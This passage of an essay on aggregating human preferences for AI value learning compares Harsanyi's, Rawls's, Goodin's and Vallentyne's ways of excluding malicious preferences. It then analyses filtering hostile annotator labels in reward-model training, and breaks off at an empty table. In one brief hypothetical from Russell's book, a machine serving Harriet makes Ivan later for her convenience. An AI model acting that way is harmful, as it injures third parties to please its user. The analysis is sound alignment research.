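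A very small group of hostile people could also do great damage if the aggregation rule gave them leverage. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this in a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that proposal, delegates representing different views negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate gets complete control. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, the other 99% want heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Failure to agree is then worth

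0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the 99%. They would do slightly better with nothing at all, so the 1% could demand almost everything in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky's conclusion is that negotiations should not start from a random dictator. This repair changes how preferences combine and leaves the hostile preferences in place.

Designers also have to make several choices that can't be settled by extrapolation. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The AI could reconsider these questions later, but its answers would depend on the original settings, much as women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers have to choose the starting point and that different starting points might lead to different stable results.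 If so, extrapolation would have the same defect as the voting rule that could settle on either "only A" or "only B".

### Thin and thick corrections

In principle, a person could want other people to suffer, have no false beliefs or conflicting desires, and still approve of wanting this after any amount of thought. The philosopher Sharon Street calls such a person the ideally coherent Caligula, after the Roman emperor. She holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, and accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people.

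None of the corrections so far would change Caligula's preference. They are thin, meaning they rely only on facts, logic and the person's own standards. A thick correction would also count people as reflecting well only if they came to care about others or reject worthless aims. It would remove Caligula's preference, but only because the designers had built a moral standard into their idea of good reflection.

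Some philosophers think that being rational already includes choosing aims worth having, so in their view the thick version adds nothing to rationality. Gabriel names Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen among them. On this view, Caligula is mistaken about what he has reason to do, just as Ron is mistaken about medicine. But Gabriel notes that other philosophers reject this view, and that those who accept it disagree about which aims are worth having. Ron's error shows up when he takes medicine B and stays ill, but nothing comparable would show Caligula that he is mistaken.

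A standard that looks medical can in fact be a thick one. Harsanyi counts only genuine preferences, which excludes compulsions such as endless hand-washing. Discussing Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, he reasons that the more pointless a preference looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. Designers could dismiss Caligula on the same grounds. But an unusual desire may look pointless only because the observer doesn't share it. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and Baum warns designers who want to exclude antisocial people that conceptions of mental illness have changed dramatically over time.

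Empathy gives people knowledge of what an injury feels like, but that knowledge alone would not remove a sadist's desire to injure. Harsanyi proposes comparing two people's satisfaction by imagining oneself in each person's position, with that person's own attitudes, and asking which position one would prefer. A sadist who did this accurately would learn how bad it is to be his victim. He would not want to change places, but he wants the victim to be in that position, so the exercise would only confirm that he was getting what he wanted. Designers could remove the sadism by requiring him to mind the victim's pain as much as his own, but they would then be imposing the moral principle of impartiality rather than giving him more information.

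The same difficulty arises in correcting victims' preferences. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that people who have always had little may learn to want little, partly because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. If the 50 people facing exclusion from the pool had grown used to such treatment, each might lose only 2 units, and their total loss would be 100 against the majority's gain of 570. To restore each person's loss to 10, the designers would have to correct a moral belief about what people are entitled to.

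### Whether people would converge

Defenders of thin corrections can reply that the Caligula example is hypothetical. Real people share a human nature, and perhaps nearly all of them would give up cruelty if they thought long and clearly enough. If so, designers would not need a thick correction. Harsanyi partly supports this reply, arguing that people have much the same basic desires, including for love, friendship, security and behaviour that fits their own moral values. But he adds that their priorities can differ widely even when they are fully informed. People can also be devoted to their friends and vicious to everyone else.

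Arbital compares extrapolation to the experimental method. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to measure it. The comparison supports agreeing on a procedure before anyone knows the result. But an electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, whereas two people's extrapolated wishes may differ. Arbital considers it unlikely that everyone's moral thinking starts from the same underlying questions. Yudkowsky likewise allows that some moral argument might persuade every open-minded person, but he doesn't expect to find one.

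Evidence for convergence would have to come from people who start out hostile. Researchers could first measure how much each participant would give up to make a member of another group worse off. They could then give a random half of the participants accurate information about that group and time to discuss it, and measure everyone again months later, in private and with real money at stake. If the convergence reply is right, hostility should fall among people from very different backgrounds, regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments, and a skilled advocate of hostility should be unable to reverse the change using only true statements. If participants moved towards the views of whoever spoke last, the study would show persuasion rather than convergence.

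Lower average hostility would not be enough, because a few people might stay just as hostile or become more so while everyone else softened. Such an experiment would also test only ordinary learning, not the vast changes in knowledge and intelligence that Yudkowsky has in mind.

History is a weaker guide. Yudkowsky cites the end of slavery and of segregated buses as moral growth, and expects future generations to be horrified by some of our own practices. Better understanding may well have contributed to those changes, but so did wars, laws and economic interests, which are not forms of reflection. We also judge these changes to be improvements by the standards they produced. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks extrapolate their own values and recoil from the result because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. Neither their horror nor our approval of a gentler future would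 show whether the extrapolation had succeeded. Baum finds similar circularity in appeals to the wisdom of crowds, if the crowd's own views decide which results are better.

### Whether idealised preferences are circular

Critics can use the choice between thin and thick corrections to charge every idealised account with circularity. Designers need a standard for which changes to a person count as improvements. If they take that standard from people's preferences, they are using preferences to justify preferences, but if they take it from anywhere else, preferences are not the account's foundation.

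Only the first half of this argument is a charge of circularity; the second is that the account is incomplete. Both halves concern where a standard gets its authority, not whether cruel preferences pass the filter, so they would apply equally if nobody had immoral preferences.

The first half also needs more support. A procedure that applies people's actual wishes about how to change, then asks the changed people again, does refer back to preferences, but it has a definite starting point. The equation x = 1 + x/2 similarly defines x in terms of itself. Starting with 0 and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Starting with 10 also leads towards 2. A self-correcting procedure becomes arbitrary if different starting points lead to different endpoints, and whether that happens with people is a factual question about convergence.

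A standard can come from outside people's preferences without being a moral one. Designers who replace Ron's false belief about medicine B rely on medical facts, not on a view about which desires are immoral. Choosing which facts to supply is less neutral, since the landlord may react differently to crime figures than to the life story of one immigrant family, and Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems to be a value-laden term. The charge that designers are bringing in a moral standard is strongest against the wish to be a better person. If "better" means morally better, they have assumed the standard they hoped to derive. If it means whatever Fred admires, they use no outside standard, but the correction won't filter out immoral preferences if Fred admires killers.

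Supporters of natural law, who hold that what is good for people depends on the kind of creatures they are, would take the second option openly. They would correct preferences using what biology, psychology and the other human sciences reveal about flourishing. This would give designers a reason to prefer the gentle Fred if they could show that cruel people do not flourish, or that other people's flourishing gives Fred a reason to hold back. Scientific evidence that torture damages its victims would not be enough, because Caligula already knows that it does and still wants to torture them.

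## Filters that state a moral standard

No thin correction removes Caligula's preference for torturing people, but designers can still exclude it by stating openly that nobody should help him satisfy it. This gives up the first premise of the circularity argument, that the aggregate determines what is right. The designers then have to defend their moral standard and decide whether to ignore the preferences it condemns or give them less weight.

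### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

The best-known exclusion is in Harsanyi's essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, reprinted in Sen and Williams's collection. The essay starts from what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. Harsanyi first corrects people's preferences for false beliefs and careless reasoning. He then leaves out of the social total any preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they are.

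His reason is that utilitarians have moral commitments to other people only because of general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of malice. A hostile person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered. So Ben's wishes for tuna and medical care count in full, but his wish to see his neighbour humiliated doesn't count.

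In *Individual preferences and social justice*, the political theorist de Vita asks how anyone can exclude preferences without straying from preference autonomy. Harsanyi has a partial answer, because preference autonomy concerns only what is good for the person who has the preference. He can admit that the humiliation would be good for Ben and deny that this gives anyone else a reason to bring it about. But Harsanyi also claims to define social utility in terms of people's personal preferences, and his list of exclusions doesn't come from those preferences. Nor does it come from the axioms of his theorem, since they lead to a weighted sum that includes malicious preferences.

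Sympathy looks more promising, but ordinary sympathy isn't enough. The theory allows goodwill towards some people to justify hurting another, as when a utilitarian takes one man's garden for the sake of 30 commuters. So Harsanyi must mean that goodwill doesn't extend to wishes for the hurt itself. But an observer who shared everyone's feelings would share both the onlookers' amusement and the debtor's shame, and could add them up. To leave out the amusement, the observer has to judge that it doesn't deserve anyone's sympathy.

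Harsanyi can't treat this limit on sympathy as a psychological fact, because people often lack sympathy for strangers and sometimes sympathize with people seeking revenge. Goodwill that extends to everyone and excludes only malice is a moral ideal.

A third possible source is rule utilitarianism, which Harsanyi defends in the same essay, but he can't use it to justify excluding malice. Rule utilitarianism judges a moral rule by what would happen if people knew the rule and utilitarians followed it. For example, if a rule allowed breaking promises whenever this did slightly more good, people could no longer rely on promises. A rule that gave weight to malice might similarly encourage people to cultivate it. But Harsanyi judges rules by social utility, from which he has already excluded malice, so this argument would assume the exclusion it is meant to justify.

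The exclusion therefore depends on a moral premise that the formal theory doesn't contain. Someone who became a utilitarian out of benevolence may already accept that premise, but someone persuaded by the axioms alone, or who agrees with Smart that no pleasure is bad in itself, has no such reason to accept it.

### Justified resentment and expensive tastes

Harsanyi's list includes resentment, which is sometimes justified. Suppose a foreman has stolen wages from 30 workers. Each would get 0.5 units of satisfaction from seeing him dismissed, and he would lose 10. Leaving aside the benefits of having an honest foreman, these are the same gains and losses as in the case of the debtor and the onlookers. If designers drop the workers' resentment, the total is −10 and the foreman keeps his job. Most people would say the workers' resentment should count and the onlookers' amusement shouldn't, but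 they would be relying on a view about what the foreman and the debtor deserve.

Harsanyi saw that he needed a more general theory. In a footnote, he cites the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we are morally obliged to respect only legitimate interests. Antisocial preferences would then be one kind of illegitimate interest. But Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for distinguishing legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

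People can also make unreasonable demands without any ill will. De Vita adapts an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which one person is content with water and soybean flour, while another is terribly unhappy without fine food and wine. A society that tried to make them equally satisfied would have to spend far more on the second. De Vita argues that we can't judge whether this demand is reasonable from the content or strength of their preferences, and that we need a standard of fairness from outside those preferences.

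### Goodin's reasons for laundering preferences

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political theorist Goodin (1995) tries to avoid appealing to an outside standard for as long as possible. He proposes "laundering" preferences, which means ignoring some of them for reasons drawn, as far as possible, from people's other preferences. Two of his five grounds for doing this resemble the corrections in the previous section: people's choices may misrepresent what they prefer, and people may wish they had different preferences.

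The next ground is mutual tolerance. People may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. This works if everyone has something to fear from other people's meddling, but the 950 residents who want to bar 50 others from the pool may have nothing to fear from those 50. Goodin concedes that the majority will never need the tolerance of some persistent minorities. He thinks only moral principles can explain why majorities accept rules protecting such groups.

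Goodin also looks for preferences that a cruel person holds without acknowledging them. He argues that a sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. The sadist's cruelty therefore implies that he wants public policy to uphold human dignity, even if he demands the opposite. Officials who refuse his demands would be respecting this deeper preference.

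The argument is clever but weak. A burglar's living depends on other people owning things, but that doesn't mean he wants the police to stop him. And some cruel people may enjoy seeing someone humiliated more if the local government organises it.

Goodin's last argument is Harsanyi's argument from sympathy, so it relies on the moral premise again. He accepts that thorough laundering may eventually need what he calls ideal-regarding principles, which are not derived from what people want.

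His reason for wanting to launder preferences is also moral. He thinks a government disrespects people when it counts others' wishes to degrade them, even if those wishes lose, so he prefers to remove such wishes from the count rather than only block bad results. With 19 onlookers, the sum would be −0.5, and the town would not publish the debtor's photograph. But the debtor would know that the town had counted the onlookers' enjoyment of his shame in favor of publishing, and had decided against it only because there were too few of them.

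People already launder some of their own preferences. Goodin cites observers of Thai village meetings, who found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would. Community-oriented values had become more important to them during the discussions. Goodin also suggests banning racist arguments from legislative debates. He admits that racist laws could still pass under other justifications, but thinks that even a polite fiction would help protect people's self-respect. He expects "principled malevolence" to survive self-laundering, since people who think their cruelty is right have no reason to hide it.

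### Rawls's order

Rawls avoids the need for laundering by settling what is just before asking what people want. In *A Theory of Justice*, he asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Those principles limit which satisfactions have value. An interest that requires injustice has no value, so it can't outweigh anything. People who enjoy seeing others with less liberty have no claim to that enjoyment, however many of them there are.

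Harsanyi excludes preferences because of the motive behind them, whereas Rawls excludes them because of what satisfying them would require. The two standards can therefore disagree:

| Preference | Harsanyi's standard | Rawls's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Onlookers want a debtor shamed for their amusement | Excludes it as malicious | Excludes it if shaming him is unjust |
| White applicants want Black rivals excluded, purely to face less competition | Counts it, since they feel no ill will | Excludes it |
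| A chess player relishes a rival's misery after a fair defeat | Excludes it as malicious | Counts it, since nobody suffers an injustice |
| Workers resent the foreman who robbed them and want him dismissed | Excludes it, if resentment always counts as antisocial | Counts it, if dismissing him is just |

Rawls's standard gives the more attractive results for the applicants and the workers. It isn't circular, because he doesn't derive justice from the preferences he excludes. But designers who adopt it need an account of justice detailed enough to determine whether publishing the debtor's photograph wrongs him. Harsanyi's standard is easier to apply in clear cases, where they only have to recognise malice.

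### Counting part of the enjoyment

Designers who want neither to ignore malicious enjoyment nor to count it in full could multiply it by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The sum for the debtor and the 30 onlookers would then be −10 + 15w, so the town would shame him only if w was more than two-thirds. The feuding neighbours lose 2 units between them when the contractor cuts their hedges and gain 6 from malice, so their sum would be −2 + 6w, and the contractor would cut the hedges if w was more than a third.

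A weight of one-half would therefore protect the debtor and give the neighbours what they both want. Many people would welcome both results. But at that weight, 41 onlookers would be enough to shame the debtor, and at a weight of one-tenth, 201 would be. No weight above zero protects him from a large enough crowd. The designers would also need a reason for choosing one-half, and it is hard to see what that could be.

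Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, proposes a middle position that doesn't use a fraction. He calls welfare unauthorised if its source is suspect under a given moral theory, as malice, envy or racism might be. Which sources are suspect depends on the theory. A person's full welfare includes welfare from every source, while their reconstructed welfare is what remains after correcting for the suspect parts.

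In Vallentyne's example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. She likes disco but not opera. He likes both equally, but also enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes. Disco gives each of them 60 units. Opera gives Robert 60 units from the music and 60 from Maria's frustration, and gives Maria nothing. Both choices total 120 units, but Vallentyne thinks Robert should play disco, because otherwise Maria loses 60 units merely to gratify his malice.

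In a second version, Maria also has a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to opera, and satisfying it gives her 70 units in all. Both are now better off with opera. A theory that ignored all suspect welfare would still choose disco, which would make both of them worse off and protect nobody.

Vallentyne states four conditions that give the results he wants in both versions. Applied to utilitarianism, they amount to three steps:

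1. Find the option with the highest total of reconstructed welfare.
2. Rule out any option that gives someone less full welfare than they would have under that one.
3. From the options that remain, choose the one with the highest total of full welfare.

(If several options tie in the first step, the second rules out an option only if it leaves someone worse off than all of the tied options would.)

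Vallentyne calls the condition behind the second step No Worsening. The other three conditions produce the last step. If the option with the highest full welfare survives No Worsening, two of them permit that option and forbid those with lower totals. If No Worsening rules that option out, the remaining condition requires choosing the best of the survivors. Vallentyne considers this condition much more controversial, and he offers all four only as first approximations.

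No Worsening protects the debtor from any number of onlookers, because shaming him would make him 10 units worse off than leaving him alone. It doesn't protect the hedges, since each neighbour would be 2 units better off without them.

The procedure also respects the Pareto principle. If everyone prefers one option to another, it never chooses the less preferred one. The preferred option gives each person more full welfare, so it survives the second step whenever the other does, and it has a higher total in the third. Kaplow and Shavell's proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns methods that put all outcomes into one fixed ranking. Under Vallentyne's procedure, the choice between two outcomes can depend on what else is available.

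He illustrates this with three ways of dividing money. In the version below, a person's reconstructed welfare equals the money they receive, but their full welfare depends only on how much more they have than the poorest person.

| Division | Money for Robert, Maria and Sue | Total | Full welfare of Robert, Maria and Sue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60, 60, 60 | 180 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
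| Robert ahead | 60, 40, 30 | 130 | 30, 10, 0 | 40 |
| Sue ahead | 40, 40, 70 | 150 | 0, 0, 30 | 30 |

Removing a losing option can change which division the procedure chooses. When all three divisions are available, equal shares has the highest reconstructed total. Neither of the others gives anyone less full welfare than equal shares does, so the procedure chooses "Robert ahead", which has a full total of 40. Without equal shares, "Sue ahead" has the highest reconstructed total. "Robert ahead" would then leave Sue with 0 instead of 30, so the procedure rules it out and chooses "Sue ahead".

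Vallentyne replies that a limit on what people can be asked to sacrifice may reasonably depend on the options available. Still, whoever lists the options can influence the result.

Another objection is that No Worsening may deny large benefits to many people to spare one person a tiny loss. Vallentyne answers that these benefits look less important if we remember that they come from racism or malice. He adds that the people who benefit can almost always compensate those who lose.

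Compensation causes trouble in the swimming pool case. The 950 residents gain 570 units from excluding the minority, and the 50 excluded people lose 500. Suppose the majority could fully compensate each of them by giving up 500 units in total. Everyone would then be at least as well off as with an open pool, and the majority would still be 70 units ahead. Unless some other option did better, Vallentyne's procedure would require the town to exclude the minority and pay them for it. Goodin would object that the town had put a price on their dignity. Vallentyne allows for theories that maximise welfare only among options that violate nobody's rights. A right to use the pool could then block the plan, but it would be a further moral standard.

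The procedure can also limit the influence of people with excessively strong tastes. In another of Vallentyne's examples, Maria gets 600 units from Bach and 550 from Beethoven, while Robert gets 50 and 60. If their preferences are counted in full, Bach wins by 650 to 610. If music matters ten times too much to Maria according to the theory, her reconstructed figures are 60 and 55, and Beethoven wins by 115 to 110. No Worsening then rules out Bach, because Robert would get 10 units less than he would from Beethoven. As with the lover of fine wine, someone has to decide how strong a taste can reasonably be.

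### Two levels of utility

James Griffin's book *Well-Being* (1986) prompted an exchange about whether utilitarians can handle cruel desires with a two-level theory. In *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (1994), Powers objected that many utilitarian theories may count fulfilling vile desires as a morally relevant contribution to a person's well-being. Griffin replied in *The Distinction Between Criterion and Decision Procedure* (1994) that the problem is even more widespread. In his view, it affects versions of utilitarianism with several basic values, if pleasure or happiness is one of them, and for the same reason it can affect non-utilitarian theories.

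The distinction in the reply's title suggests how a two-level theory could handle the debtor. A criterion is a standard for what makes an action right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. A town could accept that the onlookers' amusement is good in itself, but forbid its officials to count it because they can't measure it and people would exaggerate it. The rule's results alone would justify it, so the town would not be using a moral standard to decide what is good.

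But the criterion would still count the amusement. Suppose the officials knew that the onlookers would gain more than the debtor lost, and that shaming him would have no other effects. Shaming him would then be right by the criterion, and the rule would stop the officials from doing so. Anyone who would still object to shaming him has to reject the criterion itself.

### Russell's machines

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for AI design, according to a summary by Rohin Shah for the *Alignment Newsletter*. A machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It should initially be uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

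On their own, these principles don't separate a sadist's preferences from anyone else's. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction, but if Ben answers honestly, the machine will only become more certain that he wants his neighbour humiliated. Designers who want it to refuse to help him need a further principle, such as Harsanyi's or Rawls's.

The choice between those two matters in one of the book's examples. Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, and a machine that serves only her might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Harsanyi's exclusion does not apply because Harriet bears Ivan no ill will, but Rawls's does if it is unjust to delay him for her convenience.

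Shah reports that Russell doubts whether laws would prevent such behaviour, since a superintelligent machine could find loopholes. If each machine instead served everyone equally, Harriet's might leave to help people in Somalia who need it more, so nobody would buy one. Shah is less worried about the loopholes. He suggests that if everyone has a superintelligent machine, the ways people now penalise each other for breaking social norms may scale up too.

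### Teleological and mixed theories

A two-level theory can be teleological in Nida-Rümelin's sense, because its rule against counting malice depends only on the rule's effects on welfare. A theory that relies on Goodin's first four grounds can also be teleological, because those grounds appeal to what people want, but they don't reliably stop a hostile majority.

Harsanyi's theory is mixed because it uses a moral judgement to select which satisfied preferences to include. Vallentyne's proposal is mixed even if a theory's test for suspect welfare is nonmoral, because No Worsening limits what some people may lose for the benefit of others. Rawls's theory isn't teleological at all.

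Sen and Williams ask how far anyone can redefine "utility" and still call the result utilitarianism. They cite the economist Peter Hammond, who calls his revised measure "utility" although he says it may bear little relation to what individuals prefer. For a value learning system, whether the designers fix their definition in advance matters more than what they call it. If they change the definition whenever they dislike a result, nobody can predict what the system will do from the claim that it maximises utility.

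Anyone who defines the social good entirely in terms of people's preferences, as Harsanyi did, has to give up that definition to accept a mixed theory. People who treat the aggregate as evidence or as a fair procedure can keep their view, but they have to admit that they also rely on a moral standard that doesn't come from preferences.

Admitting that a filter applies a moral standard also gives the people it affects a chance to challenge it. If designers exclude the 30 workers' resentment as malicious, the workers can reply that the foreman stole their wages. They would find it harder to object if the designers claimed only to be working out what the workers really wanted.

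## Building a filter into reward-model training

Developers who adopt a moral standard such as Harsanyi's or Rawls's still have to turn it into a rule they can apply to data. To train a reward model, they choose whom to ask, write questions, decide which facts to include in each question, collect comparisons and fit a reward to those comparisons. They can filter something out at each of these steps.

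| Where the filter acts | What developers need to know | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How each applicant judges test cases | Losing everything a rejected applicant would have contributed | Hostile applicants give the expected answers |
| Questions | Which subjects bring out hostility | No data on those subjects | The reward model extrapolates badly from other subjects |
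| Attributes | Which facts should make no difference | Annotators lose information that may matter | Another fact correlates with the hidden one |
| Single comparisons | Why the annotator chose a response, or a rule about its content | Reviewing each label | Harmless labels disappear too |
| Part of the reward | How much each quality contributes to the score | Separate ratings for each quality | Objections to cruelty disappear along with the taste for it |

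### Choosing people and questions

In a 2022 paper, OpenAI described InstructGPT, an early language model trained with feedback from annotators it had hired. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the researchers compared applicants' answers with their own and treated agreement below 75% as a reason to reject someone. They also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts.

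Screening labellers by their overall agreement with the researchers can miss a narrow prejudice. Suppose 10% of the test questions concern ethnic minorities. An applicant who gives hostile answers to all of those but agrees with the researchers on the rest scores 90% and gets the job. Someone who thinks chatbots refuse too many harmless requests might disagree on 30% of the questions and fail. The researchers could score the questions about minorities separately, but an applicant who wants the work can often guess the expected answers. Rejecting an applicant also loses their labels on cookery and arithmetic, just as a weight of zero in Harsanyi's sum removes all of a person's preferences.

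Developers could instead leave questions that provoke hostility, such as those about asylum seekers, out of the training data. But users will still ask them, and the reward model will then score the replies based on what it learned from other questions, perhaps that annotators like confident writing.

Rewording the question put to annotators keeps the topic in the training data. Coyne contrasts asking which output best fits company policy with asking whether most people would find an output offensive. An annotator who enjoys contempt for asylum seekers can truthfully answer that most people would be offended. But this works only if he is willing to set his own taste aside, and he could just as easily claim that the contemptuous output is harmless.

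The instructions to annotators also have to be clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that such an instruction leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. If an annotator marks a contemptuous answer as harmless, developers can't tell whether he misunderstood the policy or disagrees with it.

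### Hiding an attribute

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) shows how developers can keep a prejudice out of the data without finding out who holds it. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets may tie. Freedman and colleagues used people's moral judgements to break the ties.

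They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They set aside attributes that the American exchange already used, such as medical compatibility. Of the rest, they kept only those that more people wanted to include than exclude. Most participants did not find race acceptable to consider.

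| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health-related behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Having dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The researchers used only the first three because support dropped sharply after the third. They then asked 289 other people to choose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problem). These attributes make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, so the survey produced 8,092 choices.

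The profile of a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of its comparisons, and that of a 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer won 6.4%. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to participants' choices and used its scores to break ties in simulated exchanges. Patients with the top profile received a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made little difference, so in this setting a filter matters mainly if it changes the profiles' order.

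A participant who is prejudiced against Black patients cannot act on that prejudice here, because the descriptions don't mention race. The first survey was cheap, at 85 cents per person, or $85 in all. Like a vote on which preferences should count, it avoids the circularity, but the result depends on what the majority believes. Participants approved the use of age by 80 to 10, though many 70-year-olds might consider it prejudice to rank patients by age. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions gave age as an example, which probably encouraged people to mention it.

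They also warn that subtler bias can remain. If a participant associates heavy drinking with a minority he despises, he may rank heavy drinkers last for that reason. Even choices made without prejudice could disadvantage an ethnic group if heavy drinking were more common in it. Hiding the patients' drinking would prevent both effects but would also remove a consideration that many participants thought fair.

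Attributes are harder to hide from people who judge a chatbot's answers. Developers could replace "asylum seekers" with "group X" in both the question and the replies, but annotators could not then check whether the replies were accurate.

### Removing single comparisons

Checking labels one at a time is slow. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small part of the data against written guidelines. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Each check took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between 10 and 70 cents. The team checked 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. At 2,500 a week, checking all 40 million by hand would take about 300 years and cost between $4 million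 and $28 million.

Language models therefore checked most of the other comparisons that needed it, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Two reward models, one trained only on human-checked data, helped determine which labels to keep.

This was a filter for quality, and it worked best where quality was easiest to check. In the team's tests on human-checked comparisons, the guided language models agreed with the original human labels on 93% of the objective comparisons and 84% of the subjective ones. Annotators working without language models agreed on 81% and 76%. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those in which annotators could not tell which response was better. A filter for immoral preferences would have to handle many of the comparisons this team avoided.

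A filter that followed Harsanyi's standard would also have to account for annotators' motives. In the example of the two answers about asylum seekers, 25 of 100 annotators always choose A because they like its contempt, and 30 of the other 75 choose it mostly because it is better written. All 55 labels look the same, so each has a 45% chance of coming from a hostile annotator. Deleting every label for A would remove 30 ordinary labels along with the 25 hostile ones.

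Repeated choices are better evidence of hostility than a single choice. Suppose each annotator sees several pairs of this kind, and ordinary annotators choose the contemptuous answer 40% of the time, independently each time. An annotator who chooses it three times in a row then has an 84% chance of being hostile, and one who chooses it five times in a row has a 97% chance.

But annotators who always prefer good writing would also choose A every time. To tell them apart from hostile annotators, developers would need to include pairs in which the civil answer is the better written one. They would also have to record who gave each label and pay for comparisons that serve only to reveal motives. They could ask annotators for their reasons instead, but hostile annotators may lie.

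Developers who follow Rawls's standard can ignore motives and discard any label that ranks a contemptuous answer above a civil one. This also discards the labels of people who only liked the writing, and every remaining label on these pairs favours the civil answer. Since the developers have already decided the outcome, they might as well write a rule against contempt instead of paying for comparisons.

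### Removing part of the reward

Coyne recommends collecting separate annotations for each quality, because even helpfulness combines several, such as correctness and coherence. If a reward model scores each quality separately and sums the scores, developers can remove one of the scores after training.

The kidney study shows that filtering out a preference requires a model that represents it separately. Freedman and colleagues fitted their data in two ways. One model gave each of the eight profiles a single score, with no separate part for age. The other built each profile's score from its attributes, with a coefficient for each, so someone who later decided that age should not matter could set the age coefficient to zero.

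Removing a score can backfire if most people object to the quality it measures. Suppose separate ratings show that A's better writing adds 0.60 to its lead over B and its contempt subtracts 0.40, leaving it 0.20 ahead. If the developers delete the contempt score to keep anyone's taste for contempt from counting, A's lead rises to 0.60. This removes the hostile quarter's enjoyment of the contempt, but also everyone else's larger objection to it. The developers could keep only the objections, or set a penalty for contempt themselves, but either choice requires a moral judgement about which attitudes to count.

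Annotators who rate each quality separately may also not judge each one independently. An annotator who enjoys the contempt may rate A's writing higher because of it, and part of his preference would then remain after the deletion.

### Where a classifier gets its standard

With millions of labels, developers would need a classifier, a program that sorts preferences into acceptable and immoral ones. They could train it on examples that people have sorted, or give a language model a written rule. Either way, somebody must first decide what counts as immoral.

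Whether the charge of circularity holds depends on who decides which preferences are acceptable. Of the 100 annotators who compared jokes about a colleague, 60 ranked the ethnic joke first. If the developers ask the same 100 people which preferences are acceptable, those 60 may approve of their own. A classifier trained on their answers would then learn to keep the labels that favour the joke, and might learn to discard objections to it as oversensitive. It would be circular to cite the classifier's agreement with the annotators as proof that it worked.

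The examples can instead come from other people, such as the developers or a panel of ethicists. This avoids the circularity, but the result then no longer depends only on the annotators' preferences.

A written rule leaves part of the judgement to whoever applies it. If the rule forbids "demeaning" content, a language model applying the rule has to decide whether a mild tease is demeaning. Coyne discusses this for Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, instead of human annotators, ranks responses by written principles. The model's sense of what a word means comes from its training text, and may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or a mixture of both. That text contains many people's judgements, some of them prejudiced, so the filter may introduce the kind of views it was meant to remove.

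In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues used a reward model trained on human-checked data to approximate people's "true" preferences. Fewer than 20 annotators and their guidelines therefore shaped decisions about millions of comparisons. If those annotators had shared a prejudice, the automatic stages could have spread it through the dataset, and checking the result against more labels from the same people would not have revealed it.

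### What mistakes do to the result

An imperfect filter can change which response wins. Without a filter, the labels on the two answers about asylum seekers favour A by 55 to 45, a lead of about 0.20, but the 75 ordinary annotators favour the other answer by 45 to 30.

Suppose a filter catches 80% of the hostile labels and wrongly removes 10% of the others at random. It deletes 20 of the 25 hostile labels and, on average, 3 of the 30 ordinary labels for A and 4.5 of the 45 for B. A keeps 5 hostile and 27 ordinary labels, 32 in total, and B keeps 40.5. A's lead becomes ln(32/40.5), or about −0.24, so B wins.

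The result is much closer if the filter makes the same number of mistakes but makes all of them on people who rejected A. A keeps all 30 ordinary labels and has 35 in total, while B drops to 37.5, so A's lead is about −0.07. This could happen if annotators explain their choices, because those who reject A may quote its insults, and a classifier that searches for insulting language could flag these annotators as hostile.

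The last column below shows how often the trained language model would give answer A if it started out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty for drifting from the starting model were low (β = 0.1).

| Filter | Labels for A | Labels for B | A's lead | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
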